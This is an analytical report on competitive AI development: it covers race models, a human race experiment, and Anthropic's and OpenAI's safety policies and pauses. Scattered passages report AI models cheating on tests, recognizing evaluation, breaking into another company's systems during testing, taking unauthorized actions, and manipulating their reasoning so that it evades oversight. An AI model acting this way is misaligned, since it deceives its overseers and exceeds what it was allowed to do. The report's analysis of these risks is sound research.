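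Some American officials talk as though enmity toward China were close to its maximum. Lawfare quotes Vice President Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth may be right about particular weapons, but if the American and Chinese governments both reason this way, neither can take many precautions unless it is far ahead.

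Enmity also changes how knowledge affects risk. With two teams and µ = 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk to 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and to 42 percent when everyone knows everything, so openness is safer at that level of enmity. Even within the 2013 model, then, the case for hiding capabilities holds mainly when enmity is high.

A wide gap is safe in this model because a team far behind can't win, whatever it does. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the side that is behind can still win. Two states gradually learn about a new military technology, and in each period a state can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it knows how to build makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both sides.

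A developer that trails a hostile rival may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. A gap is therefore more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard waits, and a tie is more dangerous. For a careful developer, a modest lead over a capable and hostile rival may be worse than either a tie or a very large lead.

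Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Just above 17 percent, the laggard can hold back. A small safety improvement that brings the chance below 17 percent therefore raises the overall risk, because the laggard then always deploys its most powerful version. A large enough improvement still lowers the overall risk.

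### When the stronger team can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post partly based on work with Nuño Sempere, argues that this sharp cutoff drives the race to the bottom. A team just behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety, and almost anyone would do so.

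The post replaces the cliff with a slope, so that extra effort raises the chance of winning gradually. A team should then move resources from safety to capability only if

(relative fall in the chance that its AI is safe) ÷ (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if the rival wins)

Suppose moving some researchers would make a team's AI 5 percent less likely to be safe and the team 10 percent more likely to win. The left side is then 0.5. If the rival is equally careful, and the team values the rival's success at 80 percent of its own, the loss on the right side is 0.2. This is less than 0.5, so the researchers should stay where they are. If the rival's AI is only half as likely to be safe, the rival's victory is worth 40 percent as much as the team's own. The loss rises to 0.6, which is more than 0.5, so the team should move the researchers.

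On this account, carelessness spreads, because a reckless rival gives an otherwise careful team a good reason to cut corners. It also follows that a developer can make its rivals more careful by convincing them of its own caution. (All these teams still want to win, and a team whose only aim was to avoid disaster would weigh things differently.)

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build the slope into the full model with two competing states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

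exp(m × k₁) ÷ (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The parameter m measures decisiveness, or how reliably the state with the higher score wins. At m = 0, each state has an even chance. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and more than 99 percent at m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up safety improves a developer's odds of winning by more. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether publicity does harm. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. The added danger above 6 is limited in this example, since the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49 percent with either public or private knowledge when the higher score always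 wins.

When states learn each other's positions in the race, those far apart compete less, because the leader is comfortable and the laggard sees little point in taking risks, but close rivals cut corners on safety to win. The added risk from close rivals can outweigh the reduction elsewhere when luck matters little, since a small cut in safety may then settle the result. When luck matters more, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so the reduction is larger. If positions stay private, a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and keeps taking risks in the hope of winning.

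Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public knowledge would probably have slowed that race. But knowledge sped up the race to launch satellites. After the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans how close the contest was, they put their own satellite into orbit within four months.

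These cases make the mechanism plausible, but the researchers picked them to fit the theory, so they are not a test of it. The missile example is perhaps more useful for AI, because the trouble came from a claim that nobody could check. A company that hints at a secret breakthrough, real or not, can frighten its rivals as Khrushchev did.

The decisiveness of the AI race is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which fairly describes successive large language models. If more compute reliably gives a better model, the developer with the most chips can be fairly sure of winning. But several companies sell leading models at the same time, and their ranking depends on the test, so no single win has yet ended the race. The race would become much more decisive if recursive self-improvement let the first company to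 reach some level of capability pull away from the rest.

The 2013 model also leaves out harm from the losers. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety be a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's precautions and 1 − γ on the loser's. They find that each side chooses a safety of γ/2 when neither knows any capability, enmity and µ are both 1, and the higher score always wins. That safety is 0.5 if only the winner's precautions matter (γ = 1) and 0.25 if both sides' matter equally (γ = 0.5), so the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent. In the equal case, each side gets only half the benefit of its own precautions and relies on the other for the rest, much as countries rely on each other to cut carbon emissions.

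### When rivals can watch and respond

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, but real developers watch each other for years and can respond if one speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each switch to any speed from 0 to 1 at any moment, while safety research advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company has moved beyond what safety research can handle, and it would end both companies' profits.

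A company's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Let λ stand for the danger of racing on past the safety line. The companies' behavior then depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Pacing here means holding capability to the speed of safety research.
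- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is still an equilibrium but all-out racing is not, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival kept going.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.9, both companies would earn more if they both paced, but neither can bring this about by slowing down on its own, because a rival determined to race will take the lead. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

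Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up less growth by waiting for it. Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company's newest model stays hidden until deployment, so a company that abandons restraint can build a lead before anyone notices. In the middle range, if the danger never gets too high, restraint lasts only when the hidden period is shorter than a certain limit.

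Companies can hold each other to restraint only if they can see it, which is a better argument for disclosing capabilities than any in the one-shot models. A developer deciding whether to reveal how strong its models are should ask how its rivals would respond. Disclosure is risky when the gap is small, enmity is high and a final burst of effort could win the race for good. It helps when rivals expect to keep competing and would slow down if they could trust each other. The present market seems closer to the latter case, because the runner-up can still profit and new models will follow within months.

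Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much faster competing companies go than they would under a common rule. Gan models a "takeoff" from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three competing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months. A rule that served the companies' joint interest, without counting harm to anyone else, would extend it to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

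Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose that pace. If the takeoff took less than about 13 months, or the danger at full speed were below about 12 percent, no strength of competition would make the numbers fit. The companies hurry because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates and each wants to arrive first. Removing the prize for arriving first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removing the two causes, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the gap, or 44 percent if the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Restraint by a single company achieves much less than the common rule because its rivals slow down only partway.

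Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the race to the pace of the common rule. If every company published its findings about capability at once, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A tie is the most dangerous position in the 2013 model, but there a team can break the tie by cutting corners, whereas under complete openness any advantage passes immediately to everyone. Partial openness might therefore be worse than either extreme, since it brings rivals close together and still lets one pull ahead. Gan concedes that real releases come with a delay, that companies keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

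More competitors lead to worse outcomes in most of these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A merger can then improve the outcome, but it would not reduce fears of concentrated power.

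### What people do in a simulated race

Formal models assume that developers calculate well, but human players may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

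The player in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie, but could then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who finished behind always kept the points from each round.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, give the payoffs for each round, which make it possible to work out a typical game. Over nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, players who stick to one choice can expect these points:

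| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | 49 | 27 |

Each developer does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is cautious or reckless. The same is true in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on what each developer expects its rival to do.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose unsafe development about equally often when the maximum risk was 60 percent and when it was 90 percent. In unplanned analyses, the best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. In the fullest regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had played unsafe.

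The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, those who were ahead tended to play more safely, but the effect was barely significant and disappeared when the analysis left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimated effect was the opposite. Copying a rival is also sensible under these payoffs, so it need not come from a fear of falling behind.

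The game is also a limited model of AI development because an unsafe choice endangers only the player who makes it, so nobody can cause a disaster that hurts everyone. People might be more careful if they could harm others, or less careful if they expected others to bear part of the harm.

Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven language models and found no common strategy. Models that could recite the rules often lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are poor evidence of how AI agents would behave in a real race.

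### Shorter tests before release

One sign that competition is making developers less cautious would be a cut in the time they allow for testing. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Testers often share a single connection to the model that limits how many questions they can send, so they may not have time to finish a large evaluation. The tests have also become more expensive, and models increasingly cheat on them or recognize that they are being tested.

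The race models predict shorter testing periods, but reports of them don't prove that competition is the cause. The reports come from some testers, not from a count across companies. A company that releases models more often will have less time to test each one even if no rival is near, and it may be doing more of the testing itself. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare each company's testing periods with its rivals' release dates. If the periods shrank most when a rival was about to release a model, competition would be the likely reason.

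Outside testers are also in a weak position to object. Companies give them access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios. A developer under pressure can shorten an outside test more easily than it can give up a training run, and few customers will notice.

Even a long testing period before release may come too late. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, and some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. If Hobbhahn is right, a developer adds to the danger as soon as it trains a powerful model, even if a rival releases a better one first. The loser's precautions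 then matter as well as the winner's, and in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, both sides take fewer precautions when that is true.

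## What changes when a developer puts safety first

Unlike the teams in the race models, a developer that puts safety first wants to win only to prevent a disaster. It has to decide how much of its lead to give up for precautions. It also has to decide whether to compete at all, since competing may make its rivals less careful.

### What a lead can pay for

A developer's safety cost is the time, compute or usefulness that it gives up to make a model safer. Researchers also call it the safety tax or the alignment tax. The largest share of its compute that a developer can give to safety, without falling behind a rival that gives none, is

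1 − (rival's effective compute ÷ developer's effective compute)

In the one-year example, the careful developer has 4 units of effective compute today and the rival has 3, so the careful developer can give up 25 percent. It could instead pause until the rival draws level. Both allowances shrink as the rival catches up:

| Months from now | Share of compute it can give up | Pause it can afford |
|---|---|---|
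| 0 | 25% | 11 weeks |
| 6 | 13% | 5 weeks |
| 12 | 0% | None |

If the developer gives up 25 percent of its compute, it has no lead left for a pause, so it can't do both in full.

A developer that puts safety first would presumably like to devote the most resources to safety when its models are most dangerous, but it may have none left by then. Doing some of the work early helps, because methods for monitoring models or protecting weights from theft may still be useful a year later. However, developers can't test a model before training it.

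The percentages leave out any effect of safety spending on later growth. A developer that loses customers because its model refuses too many requests will have less money for chips, and its allowance will shrink faster. On the other hand, a delay does less harm than its length suggests if new chips keep arriving. At 3-fold growth a year, a training run that starts six weeks late can use about 13 percent more hardware.

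Developers have already made some of these trades. After its models took unauthorized actions during tests in the summer of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. OpenAI believed that a little more compute would bring another leap in mathematics but kept that compute for automated research on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智 全人类都要刹车了* (2026), a Chinese account of Pachocki's essay.

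As with OpenAI's six months of work on GPT-4, not all of this cost is for safety. Protecting a model's weights from theft also protects the company's income.

### When safety work also improves the model

Some safety work also makes a model more useful, so it sets the developer back less in capability. Suppose a fifth of the compute the careful developer puts into safety raises capability as much as ordinary research would. The developer can then put 31 percent of its compute into safety today, instead of 25 percent, and stay level with the rival.

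虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a critical Chinese commentary, points out that Pachocki accepts that progress in alignment has been closely tied to progress in general capability. Training on human feedback is the best-known case. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers wanted a way to convey goals too complex to write as a formula, but the method also taught models to follow instructions, which made them far easier to sell. This reduced what each developer had to give up for safety, but it probably also drew more money into the race.

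Readable reasoning is a second case where safety and capability overlap, since it helps a model solve harder problems and lets people check the model for signs of bad intent. This overlap is shrinking. According to the commentary, Pachocki gives three reasons why the check is becoming less reliable: models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating their reasoning, and stronger models can think well without writing anything down. If the most capable designs stop producing readable reasoning, a developer that wants to keep it will have to accept a weaker model, a trade-off it didn't face before.

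A developer may also need a powerful model to do good safety research. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is a reason for safety researchers to have access to such models, but a weaker reason for their employer to be the first to train one. Pachocki wants to go further and have an automated AI researcher work on alignment. 虎嗅网 objects that OpenAI would be using something it admits it doesn't understand to solve the problem of not understanding it.

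### Whether to race or concede

This report extends the 2013 race model to show when a safety-first developer should give way. Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is 0.2 ahead of a rival whose enmity is 1. At that enmity, the leader can win with a safety level of at most 0.2, equal to its lead. A working AI of its own is worth 1 to the leader, so racing is worth 0.2.

If the leader withdraws, the rival wins, and the outcome is worth

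(rival's safety when nobody is chasing it) × (1 − leader's own enmity)

The leader's own enmity need not equal the rival's. The leader should concede when this product is more than 0.2:

| Leader's own enmity | Race | Concede to a rival that would then be fully careful | Concede to a rival that would never exceed a safety of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
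| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Whether the leader should concede or race depends on why its rival is careless. A company that skips tests because a competitor is close behind may go back to testing once the competitor drops out, but one that doesn't believe in the danger will skip them either way. At an enmity of 0.5, the leader should concede to the first kind of rival and race against the second.

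A developer with no enmity should concede even to the rival whose chance of building a working AI never exceeds 30 percent, because that is still better than the 20 percent it could manage itself. One with an enmity of 0.9 should race against every rival. So if a developer claims to care only about safety but can't name a rival it would concede to, it either thinks very badly of all its rivals or minds losing more than it admits.

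The leader usually won't know which kind of rival it faces. At an enmity of 0.5, conceding is the better choice if there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the rival would be fully careful when left alone. But a leader that is 0.4 ahead can maintain twice as much safety while racing, so it should concede only if that chance is above five in seven. A safety-first developer therefore has the strongest reason to race when its lead is large, which is also when it has the most room to slow down.

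All this assumes two competitors. If there is also a third company, 0.1 behind the rival and just as hostile, the leader's withdrawal gives the rival room for a safety level of only 0.1, so even a leader with no enmity should stay in the race. It could do better by withdrawing and giving the rival its methods. If that brought the rival up to the leader's capability, the rival's lead over the third company would grow to 0.3, leaving room for a safety level of 0.3. With more than two companies in the race, dropping out may achieve very little unless the developer also helps the one it trusts most.

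### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 Charter. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI expected to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

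OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing applies when OpenAI is behind, and in the race model a follower can gain a lot by making such a promise. For example, a follower that is 0.2 behind and has an enmity of 0.5 has an expected payoff of 0.2, because the threat that it might overtake keeps the leader's safety down to 0.4. If the follower credibly gives up the chase, a careful leader can be fully safe, and the follower's expected payoff rises to 0.5. The leader has to believe the promise, but the Charter names nobody outside OpenAI who would decide whether a rival qualifies, so a rival would have been unwise to plan around it.

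OpenAI has since stopped emphasizing stepping aside. Its April 2026 principles don't mention it, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. OpenAI instead says it expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. When several companies are close together, a joint slowdown may well be safer than conceding to one of them, for the reason the third company illustrates. But a plan for a joint slowdown also commits OpenAI to less, because the company can keep going until the others agree.

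The Charter's trigger might be relevant soon. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Pachocki expects recursive self-improvement within a few years and says that OpenAI will hold back further scaling as needed but can't manage the danger alone. Anthropic is an obvious candidate for OpenAI to help, but the two companies' history makes such a deal hard to imagine. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. In the model's terms, they had concluded that OpenAI was careless by disposition, and a developer that believes this about its main rival will race.

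### Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company's "Race to the Top" aims to show that responsible practices are possible and to use market pressure to spread them. The simplest defense of a company like Anthropic is that a careful developer should get to powerful AI before a careless one does, but Amodei writes that "Race to the Top" doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI".

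When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that others can adopt and risk analyses that help the public judge the industry.

If rivals copy Anthropic's precautions, Anthropic can make them safer without beating them. There is some evidence that they do. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies that have followed, and say that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a written framework is easy to copy, and the evidence would be more convincing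 if rivals copied a precaution that delayed their progress by months.

Amodei hasn't completely given up the outrunning argument. He says one reason not to stop is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His denial covers Anthropic's commercial competitors, but he still reasons about China much as Dr. Good's supporters would.

### The charge that careful developers speed up the race

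Amodei concedes that his strategy involves a "real tension", because the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall and says the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead.

Critics think a safety-focused developer does more harm by speeding up the field than good by setting an example. Several of Anthropic's founders had already helped to speed up the field at OpenAI, where they worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, which would have built up a lead it could use to work on safety. But GPT-3's release in 2020 persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into large language models. On this view, Anthropic then made things worse by becoming a second strong company, because OpenAI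 had to answer each of Anthropic's products with something better.

One reply is that releasing a product a few months early doesn't bring every later system forward by the same amount, since research continues in the meantime. Another is that a single company has less influence on the pace as more well-funded rivals enter. Both replies are somewhat persuasive for a company that was one of many, but they are harder to make for Anthropic at the end of 2026, when its model leads at least one major ranking.

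In the 2013 model, adding a third identical team to a race between two raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 percent, assuming no knowledge of capabilities and setting enmity and µ both to 1. A new team that is more careful than the others, or that makes them more careful, could bring the risk back down. But it would have to offset roughly that much added risk before the world was better off for its having joined.

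The dispute became public in the fall of 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving the industry after three years of pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Neither company is acting responsibly," and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Amodei called on companies to slow down. He described Anthropic's course as a middle way between leaving the technology to authoritarian powers and building it too fast, and said recent months had convinced him that this course required more prudence.

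In November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety led the publication of *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company had tried to get companies to compete on safety.

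The signatories don't show that the world would be safer without Anthropic. Showing that would require estimating what OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers would have done in its absence. Adler's remark doesn't provide such an estimate either, and a leading company could be the most likely to cause a disaster because it is ahead. Coxon's case is more relevant to Amodei's argument. He joined Anthropic because it seemed more cautious, which fits the recruitment argument, and then said publicly that it wasn't cautious enough. The pressure that Amodei hopes to put on rivals can also work on Anthropic.

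### Policies that depend on what rivals do

A developer can stay in the race and tie its precautions to its rivals' conduct. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new policy has no such general commitment.

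Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it couldn't make a strong public case for joint action. Governments had been slow to act on safety. And one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. (A RAND report had described protection against the most capable states' top-priority attacks as "currently not possible".)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed the policy because it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for.

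The policy now includes three commitments that depend on competitors:

| What Anthropic knows | What it commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does |
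| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily with a delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

The first commitment is close to what the leader does in the race model, which is to take as much care as its lead allows. But none of the commitments covers a careless rival close behind, which is the worry about compute races. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances but doesn't promise one.

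Secrecy weakens all three commitments, because each requires clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Williams and Freund explain that this matters more than it used to because Anthropic now starts from a lower level of precaution and adds to it if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from a high level and could lower it if rivals didn't match it. When nobody can tell what rivals are doing, the old rule may leave a company more cautious than it needs to be, and the new one may leave it not cautious enough.

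Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that calls the risk too high but still justifies a release will get less attention. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favorably. Under the old rules, crossing a threshold could force a costly pause, so Anthropic had a reason to deny that it had crossed one. They also think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep, and they value the regular risk reports it now has to publish, which cover some models it uses only internally.

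How much Anthropic gave up depends on what it had promised, and its promise to pause was never unconditional. The original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and the second version widened this exception to any rival about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people had thought the promise was unconditional, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant quoted an earlier description of such commitments, which said that developers would delay "if needed", and argued that it would be odd if this had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but kept its existing safeguards. The MisAnthropic signatories complain that it "quietly weakened its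 safety pledges", but it explained the change in a long public post.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy, also has an exception. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that this didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

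Such exceptions are sensible in one respect. If a dangerous ability is already available to anyone who wants it, one more company's refusal to offer it protects few people. That reasoning is strongest for misuse and much weaker for loss of control, since every additional poorly controlled model adds danger. The exceptions also mean that a single reckless release can lower the standard for all companies, if each promises only to be somewhat more careful than the least careful one.

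### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model from November to January. The delay is at least six weeks, and the company may extend it. Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put the American companies' usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months.

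A six-week pause is a little under half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trails the frontier. In the one-year example, the careful developer could pause that long today and stay ahead, but not six months from now. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is probably shorter than its lead over Moonshot, so the delay could let OpenAI overtake it without letting a Chinese developer do so.

Over the summer, Anthropic had already stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two security incidents, becoming the second of the leading laboratories to disclose a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Amodei says that no incident prompted the new delay. If so, the delay is better evidence than the summer pause that Anthropic is willing to give up some of its lead, because almost any company would stop to investigate after such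 incidents.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Those 100 are about 2 percent of a staff of more than 5,000, though they must be a larger share of the people who make models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes a further experiment in which Anthropic, after training a model that advances the frontier, will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. That is about a fifth of the wait Amodei proposes for the whole industry, which is perhaps 60 to 90 days.

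The shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a forum post, had imagined a much harsher case, in which Anthropic uses up a two-month lead under its new policy and loses perhaps $2 billion of its value a day. The post suggests that under that pressure the company would look for the cheapest fix instead of stopping its training runs immediately. One morning's rise in the share price doesn't refute this, because in the imagined case Anthropic finds that its safeguards have failed, while in the real one it announced a limited delay and said that nothing had gone wrong.

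Some readers questioned how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would be using the time and chips for post-training anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought the staff transfers did make the change a sacrifice, but believed OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that fall. If so, Anthropic may have slowed down without losing much ground to OpenAI.

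RogerDearnaley also argued against stopping alone. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60 percent chance when someone else does, stopping unilaterally is a bad bet. The arithmetic is right, but the 60 percent applies to a rival that is still hurrying. If competition is what makes the rival hurry, the odds might rise above 80 percent once nobody is close behind it. In a crowded field, though, Anthropic's withdrawal might hardly change the rival's pace.

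Companies that are behind have less reason to follow Anthropic's example. 虎嗅网 argued in September that those who are behind will never catch up if they slow down, and that international coordination, outside audits and mandatory standards would fix today's ranking in law. It urged China to keep to its own pace. Anyone who sees American restraint this way will treat a six-week delay as a chance to catch up.

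Outsiders can't yet tell whether Anthropic has been using its chips less to advance its next model. The independent evaluators who now work inside the company with employee-like access might be able to find out. Rivals would learn how much Anthropic had given up only if it let the evaluators publish the answer, and those rivals could use the same figures to work out how much time they had to overtake it.

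## Publishing or withholding methods and results

The main safety argument for keeping methods secret is that a developer that slows down, as Anthropic says it is doing, loses less ground if its rivals can't use its discoveries in the meantime. The argument is strongest for a developer whose lead comes from better ideas rather than more chips, and much weaker if rivals can work out the ideas within a few months.

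### What a secret method protects

In the one-year example, the careful developer has 4 units of effective compute against the rival's 3, with a third of the rival's hardware. If the careful developer's methods get out today, the rival's position changes at once:

| What the rival learns | Rival's effective compute | Who is ahead, and by how much |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | Careful developer, by 2.5 months |
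| Enough to double its efficiency | 6 | Rival, by 4.4 months |
| Everything | 12 | Rival, by 12 months |

A small laboratory with half a unit of hardware and an efficiency of 1 would also quadruple its effective compute by learning all the methods, but only from 0.5 to 2, which would still leave it well behind. Once everyone uses the same methods, the developer with the most chips leads, so publication helps a compute-rich rival most.

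Even perfect secrecy wouldn't preserve the careful developer's lead for more than a year, but it would limit how far the rival then pulls ahead. After two years the careful developer has 36 units of effective compute. The rival has 48 using its own methods, and would have 192 if it had the careful developer's methods.

### How ideas reach rivals

Publishing a paper is the quickest way for a method to reach rivals, but they also have to be able to use what they read. Bostrom points out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so an inventor who publishes still has a short head start. Companies do original research partly to build the skill they need to use other people's research. AI research agents may shorten the delay, though in Epoch AI's test in October, even models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper couldn't fully reproduce the method's benefit.

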